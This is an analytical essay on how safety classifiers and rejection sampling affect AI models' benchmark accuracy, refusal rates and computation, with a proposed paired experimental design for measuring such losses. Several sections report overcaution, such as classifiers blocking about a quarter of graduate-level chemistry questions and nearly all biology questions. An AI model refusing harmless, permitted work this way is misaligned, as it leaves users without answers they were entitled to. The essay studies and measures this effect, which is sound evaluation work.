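Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers and measured how often the system refused requests. One classifier checks the user's request. Another scores the answer after every token and stops it if the score passes a threshold. In the main refusal test, the classifiers guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet against requests related to chemical weapons.

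The 0.38-point rise in refusals amounts to about 19 of the 5,000 conversations the researchers sampled at random from Anthropic's chat service. A version of the filter with different rules had a false positive rate of about 1.74% on the same service, so the rate depends partly on what the operator wants to prohibit.

As with Redwood's win rate, the researchers chose the thresholds partly to keep false positives low. They tried many combinations and kept the one that caught the most attacks within certain limits, one of which was that false positives could rise by no more than 0.5 points on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot use. The small increase on Anthropic's own traffic is therefore unsurprising, and less informative than how much protection the classifiers gave within those limits. The guarded system blocked 95% of attacks in an automated test, compared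 with 14% without the classifiers.

The false positive rate varied much more on exam questions. It was 1.50% on chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice benchmark, but 26.05% on graduate-level chemistry questions from GPQA. The subject alone can't explain this difference. Perhaps the classifiers reacted to the technical detail in the harder questions, which may look more like weapons work.

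These refusal rates give a rough idea of the effect on accuracy. Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly, the classifiers block correct and wrong answers equally often, and a refusal counts as wrong. Its score would fall to about 59% on the MMLU questions and 44% on the GPQA questions.

Anthropic's 2026 successor uses two stages. According to Ball and Haupt, a second classifier checks only the conversations that the first can't classify confidently. Published tests of the successor have focused on refusals, computation and resistance to attack rather than benchmark accuracy.

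### One model with and without its classifiers

Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 allows a more direct comparison because the two models have the same weights. Anthropic offers Mythos only to vetted partners and tested it without safeguards to measure the underlying model. Fable is for general use and has classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, frontier AI development, and attempts to train other models on its outputs. When a classifier intervened in Fable's tests, the older Claude Opus 4.8 took over.

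Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, adds results for a newer test. The table shows every test for which the two documents give a separate score for each configuration.

| Test | Model version | Mythos, no classifiers | Fable, with classifiers | Difference | Opus 4.8 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 5 | 95.5% | 95% | −0.5 | 88.6% |
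| SWE-bench Pro | 5 | 80.3% | 80% | −0.3 | 69.2% |
| OSWorld-Verified | 5 | 85.0% | 85.0% | 0 | 83.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 5 | 88.0% | 84.3% | −3.7 | 82.7% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 5 | 45% | 42% | −3 | – |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 5.1 | 60.9% | 55.8% | −5.1 | – |

SWE-bench Pro is a harder version of the bug-fixing test SWE-bench Verified. OSWorld-Verified tests ordinary computer tasks, such as editing documents and managing files, with a mouse and keyboard. The differences on these three tests are too small to distinguish from chance. The half-point difference on SWE-bench Verified is two or three problems out of 500, and some of it could come from rounding if Anthropic reported Fable's scores as whole numbers.

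Terminal-Bench tests models on coding and technical tasks done through a command line. On version 2.1, the classifiers interrupted 20.9% of Fable's trials, and Opus 4.8 finished them. Fable's score fell by 3.7 points, but it would have fallen by only 1.1 if Opus had done as well on those trials as it did on the whole test. If the interruptions caused the entire drop, they lowered the success rate on the affected trials by about 18 points.

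Some of this gap could be chance. Anthropic ran 445 trials of Mythos. If it ran the same number for Fable and the trials were independent, 3.7 points would be about 1.6 standard errors. But a loss larger than 1.1 points is also plausible, because Opus had to continue work that another model had started, and the classifiers may have interrupted tasks on which Opus was unusually weak.

The results on Terminal-Bench 4.0 make a real loss more likely. Fable scored lower than Mythos in both versions of the model, and the 5.1-point gap is about two standard errors. The 66 tasks include computational biology and other scientific work, which the classifiers are more likely to flag. Anthropic doesn't report the share of trials that the classifiers interrupted.

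The fallback model limits these losses. Without it, Fable would have left more than a fifth of the Terminal-Bench 2.1 trials unfinished. If it had succeeded on 88% of the rest, as Mythos did overall, it would have scored about 70% instead of 84.3%.

The paired tests all involve programming or operating a computer. None is mainly a test of biology, chemistry or general knowledge, although Terminal-Bench 4.0 includes some scientific work. Most other tests in the two documents have a score for only one configuration. On ProgramBench, where a model has to rebuild a program from its compiled version, Anthropic gave no separate result for Fable 5 because the classifiers block the central task. Mythos passed 84–93% of the hidden checks, depending on the number of attempts, and Opus 4.8 passed 79–88%. If Opus 4.8 had done all the work for Fable 5, the classifiers would have lowered the score by about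 five points on a task with many legitimate uses.

The filter is partly meant to lower scores on cybersecurity tests, because these tests measure skills that Anthropic wants to withhold from general users. Anthropic reports that the classifiers fired consistently on all the cyber capability tests, which made Fable 5.1's results nearly identical to Opus 4.8's, so it published only Mythos's scores. Counting the whole difference as damage to legitimate work would be misleading.

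### How evaluators score a refusal

Outside evaluators couldn't repeat Anthropic's comparison because Mythos 5 was not publicly available. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI article, most evaluators used the API, where Fable returned a refusal if the classifiers flagged a question. The evaluator then had to either send the question to Opus 4.8 or count it as a failure. In Anthropic's own applications, Opus answered flagged questions automatically.

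Vals AI published scores for both choices. The table shows Vals AI's results on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 science questions, next to Anthropic's score for Mythos.

| Evaluator and model | Treatment of flagged questions | GPQA Diamond score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Mythos 5 | No classifiers | 94.1% |
| Vals AI, Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 answers | 93.18% |
| Vals AI, Fable 5 | Refusal counts as wrong | 55.56% |

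The two Vals AI scores differ by 37.6 points because Opus correctly answered many of the questions that were refused. If Fable was right on 94.1% of the questions it answered, the classifiers must have blocked about 41% of the test, and Opus got about 92% of those questions right. A user with the fallback would hardly notice a loss of accuracy on this test, but without it would get no answer to about two in five questions.

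The same choice barely affected Vals AI's overall index, which covers a broad range of economically useful tasks. Fable scored 75.14% with the fallback and 74.92% with refusals counted as failures. Vals AI also found that Fable refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.

Artificial Analysis, another evaluator, published only blended scores. Opus answered about 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index, mostly science questions, and Fable still ranked first. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 expert-level questions, Fable refused 9% of the questions and scored 53%. Mythos scored 59.0% without tools in Anthropic's test. The classifiers probably explain little of this six-point gap, because to cause all of it they would have had to lower accuracy by about 67 points on the refused questions, even with Opus answering them. The scores more likely differ because the two organisations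 ran the test differently.

Some evaluators report results separately for tasks that the classifiers didn't flag. On Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long tasks, Fable passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed by itself and 17.6% of the flagged tasks, in which Opus took over. The flagged tasks were no harder for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which passed 23.8% of the tasks that Fable completed alone and 24.0% overall. So the switch to Opus, rather than the difficulty of the tasks, probably lowered Fable's results.

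The size of that effect is unclear because the figures are not quite consistent. The evaluators reported that Fable refused about 35% of tasks, but its overall pass rate of 22.0% implies that Opus was involved in only about 15% of the tasks they counted.

Leaving out refused questions can also distort a score, because refusals aren't random and the remaining questions are not a fair sample of the test. *BioFirewall* (2026) reports a test of whether language models could recognise toxins from their biological sequences. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to engage with 82.8% of toxins and 37.6% of harmless sequences, and Opus 4.8 refused 76.4% of toxins and 6.6% of harmless sequences. Excluding the refusals, instead of counting them as warnings, changed the measured detection rate by an order of magnitude. These refusals may not have come from a separate classifier, but excluding answers blocked by a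 filter can distort a benchmark score in the same way.

Scoring rules can vary even within one document. In its September tests, Anthropic gave Fable 5.1 a zero on any OSWorld 2.0 task where the safeguards intervened, which probably lowered the model's score. On most other tests, Opus 4.8 completed flagged cybersecurity tasks instead, and Opus 5 completed flagged biology tasks.

On Toolathlon, a test of office work and other tasks that use software tools, Opus 4.8 completed all or part of 11 of Fable 5.1's 324 trials, and four more counted as failures because the classifiers ended them. Those four failures lowered Fable 5.1's score by at most 1.2 points. The 11 trials involving Opus 4.8 may not have lowered it at all, since Opus 4.8 scored 79.9% on this test by itself and Fable 5.1 scored 77.8%.

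### What blocking shows about resampling

The block rate limits how much rejection sampling can change accuracy. If the classifier judges only outputs, a first output that passes is returned unchanged, so accuracy can't rise or fall by more than the share of first outputs rejected.

If a classifier rejects 1.5% of answers on a test, resampling will change accuracy by at most 1.5 percentage points. Low block rates on ordinary tasks are therefore good evidence that resampling would do little harm to accuracy on them. At a block rate of 26%, accuracy could change by up to 26 points in either direction, a range too wide to be informative.

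When refusals count as wrong, the score with blocking is also a lower limit for the score with resampling, because resampling keeps every correct answer that passed the first time and can add correct answers from later draws. If Fable's classifiers had judged only outputs, resampling would have scored at least 55.56% on GPQA Diamond. Any further gain would depend on how often the classifiers accepted a later answer to a blocked question and that answer was correct.

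For many flagged questions, sampling another answer probably wouldn't help. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the classifiers screened each prompt before it reached Fable, and resampling doesn't change the prompt. A filter on outputs could have much the same effect if it reacts to the subject, because every correct answer to a biology question is about biology. The loop would then use up its tries and return nothing. Redwood's generator could usually avoid an injury by taking the story in another direction, but a model can't change the subject of an exam question and still answer it correctly.

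Resampling would also lose the benefit of a second model. Fable lost little accuracy on GPQA Diamond with the fallback because Opus could answer most of the refused questions. That result doesn't show that Fable could have produced another answer that its classifiers would accept. An operator could resample a few times and then use a fallback model, but the paired scores don't measure how well that would work.

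Resampling may be more useful on long tasks, where even a low rate of intervention can affect most runs. When Anthropic tested teams of Fable 5.1 agents on ProgramBench, a fallback model completed at least one step in 72% of runs, but under 1% of all steps. If the classifiers flagged 0.5% of steps at random, a run of about 250 steps would have a 72% chance of containing at least one flagged step.

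A system that stopped at the first flagged step would fail most of these runs. One that resampled the step might lose very little accuracy, because a programmer can often reach the same result in several ways. But no published result shows how often a second attempt would pass the filter, or whether the program would still work.

### Nearly free, or expensive in a few fields?

On one reading of this evidence, safety filters barely reduce quality or accuracy. Constitutional Classifiers added refusals to fewer than one in 200 ordinary conversations. Fable's losses on bug fixing and computer use were negligible, and counting every refusal as a failure lowered its Vals AI index by only 0.22 points. An operator whose users mostly ask for help with writing, office work and everyday programming could reasonably conclude that lost accuracy is not a reason to avoid a filter.

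The other reading is that the filter makes the model worse for people who work in the fields it covers, even though the overall index hardly changes. Nearly every biology question that Vals AI tried led to a refusal, and the GPQA Diamond score fell by more than a third without the fallback.

The two readings are compatible, because an average can hide a large loss on a small share of questions. A benchmark's result therefore depends heavily on how many of its questions come from the guarded fields, and an operator's traffic may have a very different mix.

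Fable 5's losses were partly due to Anthropic's caution at launch, when it knowingly blocked many harmless biology questions. Anthropic later narrowed the biology classifier. It also reports that Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards have fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, though they still trigger more often than those on Opus 5. The June 2026 scores therefore shouldn't be treated as a fixed measure of how much a filter lowers accuracy.

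But Fable is not the only case of concentrated losses. The 2025 classifiers had a narrower target, chemical weapons, and their developers had tuned them to leave ordinary conversations alone, yet they still blocked about a quarter of the graduate-level chemistry questions. Better classifiers will probably reduce such losses, but the evidence so far gives little reason to expect the losses in the subjects a filter guards to be as small as those elsewhere.

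## Which benchmarks would test whether filtering is free?

In 2022, a reader of Redwood's results proposed testing the filtered system on benchmarks. Most of the benchmarks already used to evaluate GPT-Neo are multiple choice, so the model writes nothing that a filter could reject. In most of the others, there would seldom be a reason for a harm filter to reject an answer. A useful test would require the model to write answers on subjects close to the harm that the filter is meant to catch. Even with an efficient design, reliably detecting a one-point drop in accuracy takes about 7,850 questions, which is more than most benchmarks have.

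### The 2022 exchange

The proposal appeared in the comments under Redwood Research's May 2022 announcement. The commenter, who was applying to AI safety programmes at the time, thought Redwood had made a strong case for rejection sampling as a standard tool for deploying pretrained models. Filtering hadn't reduced human preference, so they hoped it wouldn't reduce benchmark performance either. They called the claim of no loss on few-shot tests "bold but defensible" and offered to do the work of checking it. (A few-shot test puts a few solved examples in the prompt, which shows a pretrained model what kind of text to continue with.)

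They suggested MultiRC, a reading comprehension test, and the wide range of other tests people had already run on GPT-Neo. The filtered system would only need to match unfiltered GPT-Neo's scores, even if those scores were low.

Ziegler, who led the project, replied as dmz. He questioned whether the classifier could be applied to normal benchmarks, since Redwood had trained it only on three-sentence prompts with one-sentence continuations, though he thought it might well work on other formats. His larger worry was that the result would be hard to interpret. Scores might fall just because the text and the generator differed from those used in training the classifier, or hold up just because the benchmarks rarely mention injuries. He suggested training a new classifier on a more general language task, possibly with a different harm in mind, and benchmarking that.

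The commenter accepted the point and added that an open-source implementation of rejection sampling, built into the code for a popular generator such as Facebook's OPT-175B, would let other researchers develop the idea further.

The commenter was right to compare the filtered system with unfiltered GPT-Neo, because that comparison separates the filter's effect from the generator's quality. The inference from preference to accuracy is much weaker, since Redwood's story sentences had no correct answers.

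Ziegler's objection holds for an experiment that reports only a total score, but an experimenter who also records which answers the filter rejects could distinguish his two explanations. If the classifier rejects one answer in a thousand, the test was too easy. If it rejects a fifth of the answers and people find hardly any injuries in those, the classifier is probably misjudging unfamiliar text.

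A loss caused by text unfamiliar to the classifier can still be real. Deployed filters meet all kinds of requests, and losing a correct answer hurts the user whether or not the classifier has seen similar questions. But nobody would use Redwood's fan-fiction filter on a reading comprehension system, so testing a new classifier would have been a better experiment.

### What GPT-Neo's existing tests measure

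MultiRC has about 10,000 questions on short paragraphs. According to the University of Pennsylvania's dataset page, *MultiRC*, the number of correct options varies by question, so a system has to judge each option separately. One question asks what children learn by playing games and sports, and its eleven options include "to follow rules" and "how to hunt". In the commenter's version of the test, the generator labels each option true or false.

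The paragraphs come from seven domains, including news, fiction and history, so injuries probably come up. But the outputs are single words, so filtering them is unlike replacing one story sentence with another. An injury classifier that also reads the prompt might reject "true" after an option stating that a soldier was shot. The loop would then redraw until it got "false", even if that was wrong. If the classifier accepted both words, the filter would do nothing, and if it rejected both, there would be no answer.

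GPT-Neo also scored too low on MultiRC for a drop to show. EleutherAI, the research group that made GPT-Neo, reports in a blog post that its accuracy was 1.6% with no solved example in the prompt and 4.7% with one. A question probably counts as right only if the model judged every option correctly. For a question with six options, coin flips would get every option right 1.6% of the time.

The table shows the model's scores on a selection of other tests. The figures come from the same blog post and from EleutherAI's *GPT-Neo 2.7B*, the model's documentation page. The CoQA and DROP scores measure how many words an answer shares with a reference answer, not the percentage of correct answers.

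| Test | Task | Does the model write an answer? | GPT-Neo's score | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | Predict the last word of a passage | No | 62.2% | Near 0% |
| HellaSwag | Pick one of four endings | No | 42.7% | 25% |
| PIQA | Pick the better of two ways to do something | No | 72.1% | 50% |
| Winogrande | Pick one of two words to fill a gap | No | 56.5% | 50% |
| MathQA | Pick one of five answers | No | 24.7% | 20% |
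| CoQA | Answer questions about a passage | Yes | 60.4 | Near 0 |
| DROP | Answer questions that need counting or arithmetic | Yes | 8.3 | Near 0 |
| MATH, six subjects | Solve competition problems | Yes | 0.1–1.9% | Near 0% |

"No" means that the test program only reads the model's probabilities. *Concepts & Architecture*, in the documentation for lm-evaluation-harness, the software that EleutherAI used, distinguishes multiple-choice tasks from generation tasks. In a multiple-choice task, the program calculates the probability the model assigns to each option after the question, and usually takes the most likely option as the model's answer. In a generation task, the model writes text until it reaches a stop marker. The lm-evaluation-harness tutorial sets up BoolQ, a yes-or-no reading test, as a multiple-choice task and GSM8K's maths problems as a generation task.

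An output filter has nothing to reject in a test of the first kind, so the score stays the same however strict the filter is. A researcher who ran GPT-Neo's standard tests with the filter on would find no loss on most of them, but that result wouldn't show whether filtering lowers the quality of generated text.

To adapt such a test, the program could run the classifier on each option, discard any it rejects, and choose the most likely of the rest. This gives the same ranking as true rejection sampling, because filtering divides every surviving probability by the same number. The answer can change only when the classifier rejects the model's first choice. HellaSwag would suit this best, since its options are short descriptions of what happens next, much like Redwood's continuations. However, it still wouldn't test how well the filtered model writes, since the model only chooses between given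 options.

GPT-Neo has to write its own answers on MATH and DROP, but its scores are so close to zero that a filter could hardly lower them. CoQA also requires answers in the model's own words, and GPT-Neo's score of about 60 leaves room for a filter to raise or lower it. Its passages include stories and news. CoQA would be a better choice than MultiRC for settling the 2022 question with the original generator, provided that researchers first trained the injury classifier on questions and answers.

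They would also have to measure the score of Redwood's unfiltered model again. Redwood had trained its copy of GPT-Neo further on fan fiction, and extra training can change benchmark scores a lot. When EleutherAI trained the same model briefly on a collection of other tests, its LAMBADA accuracy fell from 62.2% to 38.7%. Anyone who compared Redwood's filtered system with GPT-Neo's published scores could easily blame the filter for a loss caused by the extra training.

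The prompt can affect accuracy just as much. Adding one solved example lowered GPT-Neo's accuracy on SST, a test of classifying film reviews as positive or negative, from 79% to 49%. The filtered and unfiltered systems therefore need identical prompts.

In its documentation, EleutherAI recommends having a person curate or filter GPT-Neo's outputs before release, both to remove undesirable content and to improve quality.

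### What makes a test informative

Even when the model writes its answers, a benchmark can detect a loss only if the filter rejects often enough. If it rejects 0.5% of first answers, accuracy can fall by at most half a point. On small tests, even a larger drop may not be statistically significant. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026), which examines how to choose between coding agents, points out that two systems must disagree on at least six questions, all in the same direction, before an exact test finds a significant difference. Six fair coin flips all land the same way 3.1% of the time, which is below the usual 5% threshold, but five do so 6.3% of the time. A filter that rejects 2% of answers on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond replaces about four, so the result would not be significant even if all four went from right to wrong.

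The benchmark also needs some correct answers that resemble what the filter rejects. If the classifier reacts only to text unrelated to correctness, accuracy will not change. Accuracy is at risk on questions where a good answer needs details that the classifier flags, such as quantities in a chemistry problem or an exploit in a security exercise.

A filter can lower a benchmark score by rejecting correct answers that break its rule or by mistakenly rejecting correct answers that don't, and a better classifier can reduce only the second kind of loss. Suppose a reading test asks what happened to a boy who fell from a tree, and the correct answer is that he broke his arm. A filter that blocks descriptions of injuries should reject that answer, so even a perfect classifier would lower the score. But if the correct answer is that he landed in a haystack, rejecting it would be a classifier error.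 People should therefore label which correct answers break the filter's rule, and the experimenter should report accuracy separately for questions whose correct answers are permitted.

Finally, the generator should be right about half the time. In the earlier accuracy example, a classifier that accepted 70% of correct answers and 80% of wrong ones lowered accuracy from 60% to 57%. If the generator were right 98% of the time on every question, the same classifier would lower accuracy only to 97.7%, because almost any replacement answer would also be correct. If it were right 2% of the time, accuracy would fall to 1.8%. Both of these smaller losses would be very hard to detect.

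Saturated tests, on which the best models score close to 100%, hide most of the harm done when a filter replaces one answer with another. They can still show that questions went unanswered, as GPQA Diamond did for Claude Fable 5.

### How common benchmarks compare

| Test | What the model writes | When a harm filter would reject it | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC | "True" or "false" for each option | Almost never | None |
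| LAMBADA | At most one word | Rarely | Little, even if the model writes the word |
| HellaSwag | Nothing, unless adapted | When an ending describes the harm | Small models, with the classifier applied to each ending |
| GSM8K | A worked solution | Hardly ever | Checking that the filter leaves harmless subjects alone |
| Code generation | A program | Often, if the filter targets hacking and the task concerns security | Accuracy under a cybersecurity filter |
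| GPQA | Reasoning, then a letter | Often, if the filter targets chemistry or biology | Accuracy under a weapons filter |
| Long-form writing | Several paragraphs | Often, if the subject suits the filter | Human preference |
| XSTest, OR-Bench | A reply to a harmless request that looks harmful | Often, by design | False positives and unanswered prompts |

GPQA comes closest to meeting all the conditions for testing a chemistry or biology filter. Anthropic's 2025 classifiers refused about a quarter of its chemistry questions, and good answers contain a lot of technical detail. GPQA is multiple-choice, and an evaluator who compared only the probabilities of the four letters would learn nothing about filtering, because there would be no text to filter. NVIDIA's *LM Harness Evaluation Type* gives settings for a version in which the model writes out its reasoning and the program extracts the answer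 from the text.

Guessing can hide part of the damage on GPQA. If the filter rejects detailed reasoning and then accepts a vague paragraph ending in a random letter, the answer will still be right a quarter of the time. The score would therefore understate the harm to a user who needed the reasoning.

On GSM8K, by contrast, a classifier for injuries or weapons should almost never flag a problem about pencils or train tickets, so the benchmark is useful only for checking false positives outside the filtered subject. Code generation is similar for most filters. A hacking classifier might flag a short exercise in sorting a list about as often as it flags arithmetic, but correct code for a network scanner can look a lot like an attack.

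Long-form writing has no answer key, so it can only extend Redwood's preference result to longer texts.

XSTest and OR-Bench test for over-refusal, which is when a system refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. XSTest has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. OR-Bench has about 80,000 prompts, including a harder subset of roughly 1,000. Filters tend to make mistakes on harmless text that looks harmful, so these benchmarks show a filter's worst-case false positive rate.

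But they usually record only whether the system answered, which is a better measure for a filter that blocks outputs than for rejection sampling. Rejection sampling might keep drawing until the classifier accepts a bland paragraph about Python that never explains how to stop the process. That would count as an answer, so the filter would seem not to have reduced quality. People or a second model would have to judge whether the replies were correct and useful. A low score might also come from a generator trained to refuse, so the unfiltered system has to be tested too.

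Most tests with an answer key are now too easy for the leading models of 2026. These models get nearly everything right on MultiRC, LAMBADA, HellaSwag, GSM8K and short programming exercises, and the best scores on GPQA Diamond and SWE-bench Verified are around 95%. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) found no significant difference within any of the 29 neighbouring pairs among the top thirty entries on SWE-bench Verified.

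For small pretrained models, LAMBADA, HellaSwag and CoQA are still at a useful difficulty, while GPQA is far too hard. GSM8K suits open models of a few billion parameters better than it suits GPT-Neo, which solved about one in a thousand of the easiest problems in MATH. For the largest models, Humanity's Last Exam is more promising, since Claude Mythos 5 scored 59% on it without tools and Fable's classifiers rejected 9% of its questions.

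### Designing the comparison

The experiment needs a generator, a classifier trained on text like the test's, and a benchmark that satisfies the conditions above. At least half of the questions should come from the subject that the filter guards, with separate results for that half, because a loss confined to it would otherwise shrink in the average. The procedure could then run as follows:

1. Choose several thresholds in advance, for example ones that reject about 2%, 10%, 30% and 50% of answers, and name one as the main test.
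2. For each question, draw up to 100 answers from the generator and keep them in order.
3. Take the first draw as the unfiltered answer.
4. For each threshold, take the first draw that the classifier accepts as the filtered answer. If it accepts none, record that the question went unanswered.
5. Mark all of these answers against the key.

The two systems share their first draw, so they can give different results only when the classifier rejects it. An invented example with four questions shows what can happen.

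| Question | First draw | Second draw | Unfiltered result | Filtered result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct, accepted | Not needed | Correct | Correct |
| 2 | Correct, rejected | Wrong, accepted | Correct | Wrong |
| 3 | Wrong, rejected | Correct, accepted | Wrong | Correct |
| 4 | Correct, rejected | Rejected, as are all later draws | Correct | No answer |

Each system's answer still has the right distribution on its own, because the unfiltered answer is an ordinary draw and the filtered one is what rejection sampling would have returned. Sharing the first draw removes the chance differences that would arise if each system answered question 1 separately. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends comparing systems question by question because this reduces noise without extra effort, and notes that the noise in the difference can fall to zero when the two systems' results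 are perfectly correlated. Here they are perfectly correlated on every question where the first draw passes.

The generator also has to vary its answers, which some benchmark settings prevent. NVIDIA's example settings for GPQA Diamond use a temperature of 1, which normally allows plenty of variety, but they also limit each choice to the most likely tokens that together make up 1% of the probability, which nearly always leaves a single token. The experiment should use the operator's deployment settings. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, also advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, because doing so changes the model's behaviour and can increase the noise.

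Results should list unanswered questions separately from wrong answers. A two-point drop in the filtered system's accuracy could mean two more wrong answers per hundred questions or two more refusals, and the difference matters to an operator. Any comparison of accuracy on answered questions alone should use the unfiltered system's results for those same questions, because the unanswered ones are probably not typical.

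A second run should replace the classifier with a random filter that rejects just as often. Random rejection can't favour correct or wrong answers, so any change in accuracy beyond chance must come from something other than selection, such as a bug that cuts later draws short. Matching the rejection rate on each question helps because the random filter then leaves about as many questions unanswered as the classifier does. The classifier might reject every draw on a few questions, but a random filter that rejected 30% of draws on every question would almost never reject 100 in a row.

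*A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026) describes a similar design for testing whether faster ways of running a model make its outputs worse. It includes comparisons with no true difference and changes already known to reduce quality. The experiment detected both known losses and ranked them correctly, but their measured sizes differed from the predictions by about a factor of two.

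Researchers can easily build a filter with a known loss by using the answer key to reject a random 20% of correct answers and none of the wrong ones. If the generator is right 60% of the time on every question, accuracy should fall to 54.5%. If an experiment doesn't detect a drop of that size, its finding of no loss from the real filter can't be trusted.

### How many questions a one-point drop requires

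Suppose the unfiltered system scores 60% and the experimenter wants to detect a drop to 59%. The usual standard is a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no drop and an 80% chance of detecting the drop when there is one. This requires the true drop to be at least 2.80 standard errors (1.96 for the false-alarm rate plus 0.84 for the detection rate), so the standard error can be at most 1/2.80, or about 0.36 percentage points.

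If each system answers its own separate set of questions, both scores are noisy. A result that is right with probability 0.6 has a variance of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so the difference between two averages over n questions has a variance of 0.48/n. The standard formula, which *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) sets out for an experiment on language models' decisions, then gives

n = 0.48 × (2.80/0.01)², or about 37,700 questions for each system.

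In the paired design, only the questions on which the two results differ add noise. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) gives the corresponding formula for a test called McNemar's, which ignores every question that both systems get right or both get wrong. If the results differ on 10% of questions, then

n = 0.10 × (2.80/0.01)², or about 7,850 questions in total.

With a one-point drop, that 10% would consist of 5.5% of questions going from right to wrong and 4.5% going the other way.

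A filter as strict as Redwood's could plausibly change 10% of results. In an example of Miller's, questions are spread evenly from ones the model always gets wrong to ones it always gets right. For two independent answers to the same question, one is then right and the other wrong a third of the time. If the filter rejects 30% of first draws, regardless of difficulty, and replaces them with new ones, about 10% of results will change. If the filtered and unfiltered systems answered the same questions without sharing the first draw, a third of results would differ and the experiment would need about 26,200 questions.

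The table shows the smallest drop in score that several well-known tests could detect with 80% probability. It assumes a score of 60% and, in the paired design, results that differ on 10% of questions.

| Test | Questions | Separate questions for each system | Paired design |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (short Python functions) | 164 | 15 points | 6.9 points |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 14 points | 6.3 points |
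| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 8.7 points | 4.0 points |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 5.3 points | 2.4 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 3.9 points | 1.8 points |
| MATH | 5,000 | 2.7 points | 1.3 points |

None of these benchmarks could reliably detect a one-point drop with one pair of answers per question. The tests closest in subject to what safety filters block are among the smallest, so a three- or four-point loss on GPQA Diamond would probably go unnoticed.

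An experimenter can compensate by repeating the procedure with new draws. Six runs through GSM8K would give 7,914 pairs of answers. Miller warns against treating several answers to one question as independent, and recommends averaging them within each question before calculating the error. Repetition reduces the noise from random draws, but not the uncertainty about whether these questions are typical. If a filter ruins the answers to only five of 198 questions, an experimenter can measure that loss precisely with more draws but still won't know how many such questions a different test would contain.

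Reading tests have a related problem because they often ask several questions about one passage. Miller found that accounting for this grouping in real DROP results made the standard error about three times as large. If the same ratio applied to the difference between filtered and unfiltered answers, the experiment would need about 73,000 questions instead of 7,850. The effect of grouping could well be strong for an injury filter on CoQA or MultiRC, since one violent passage might cause rejections on every question about it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

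Testing four thresholds also raises the chance of a false alarm, to as much as 19% if the four results are independent. Naming the main threshold in advance avoids this problem for the result at that threshold.

### When "no significant drop" isn't enough

Showing that filtering causes no loss is different from failing to find one, because a small or noisy experiment will usually find no significant drop, whatever the filter does. The paper on faster ways of running models makes this distinction explicitly. It sets in advance the smallest loss worth caring about, and counts two systems as equivalent only if the 90% confidence interval for their difference lies entirely within that margin. *When One Step Is Enough* (2026) applies the same rule to robot control, where each matched trial ends in success or failure, as each benchmark question does here.

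Suppose an experimenter runs the paired design once on GSM8K, and the results differ on 10% of questions, with equal numbers of gains and losses. The measured difference in accuracy is zero, but its 90% confidence interval runs from a loss of 1.4 points to a gain of 1.4 points, so the result would not support a claim that the filter lowers accuracy by less than one point. The experiment would need about 8,560 questions to have an 80% chance of supporting that claim if the filter has no effect on accuracy.

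A large benchmark doesn't help if the filter rarely rejects anything. On 10,000 questions unrelated to chemistry, a chemistry filter might never reject an answer, and the confidence interval for its effect would shrink to a point at zero. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out more generally that a benchmark can have enough questions to separate two systems and still fail to measure what matters. A claim of equivalence should therefore include the share of first draws that the filter rejected, overall and in the subject it guards.

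## What does filtering cost in computation, and can training replace it?

Rejection sampling needs 1/A draws on average for a prompt with acceptance rate A. Redwood's one-sentence outputs took 2 to 2.5 draws, but the number can grow exponentially with text length. Operators can reduce the computation by checking text in pieces or stopping bad drafts early. They can also train the generator to write acceptable text on the first attempt. However, training can change outputs that a filter would have accepted, and the trained model may still write some harmful ones.

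### How many draws a filter needs

Let E be the average number of draws for one prompt. The loop always makes one draw. The classifier rejects it with probability 1 − A, in which case the loop starts over and makes another E draws on average. So E = 1 + (1 − A)E, which gives E = 1/A.

The average number of draws over many prompts is the mean of 1/A, where A is a prompt's acceptance rate, so a few prompts with low rates can raise it a lot. That is why Redwood's loop needed 2 to 2.5 draws per sentence rather than the 1.4 expected from its 30% rejection rate on random continuations.

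Computation rises by less than this because the generator reads the prompt only once. Suppose the prompt has 60 tokens, each continuation has 20, and computation is proportional to tokens times parameters. One unfiltered continuation then takes 80 units of computation. In the filtered system, each draw takes 20 units for writing and about 9 for the classifier, which is a ninth of the generator's size but reads the prompt again each time. With 2 to 2.5 draws, the total is 118 to 132 units, an increase of about 50% to 65%. A blocking system never redraws, so its only extra computation is the classifier, which added 23.7% in Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers.

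Waiting time rises more than computation, because a model reads a prompt quickly but writes one token at a time. A program can shorten the wait by writing several drafts at once. With an acceptance rate of 40%, a batch of five contains at least one acceptable draft 92% of the time, but working in batches takes 5.4 drafts on average, compared with 2.5 when drafts are written one at a time. The program also has to number the drafts in advance and return the first acceptable one in that order, because returning whichever acceptable draft finished first would favour short texts.

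Limiting the number of tries caps the computation but loses some prompts. Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization*, used rejection sampling to evaluate ways of making models less inclined to side with users who ask for personal advice. Small models sometimes criticised the grammar of the user's message or simply continued it, so a judge model checked only that each reply engaged with the message, not whether it was harmful. After five failed tries, the researchers dropped the prompt.

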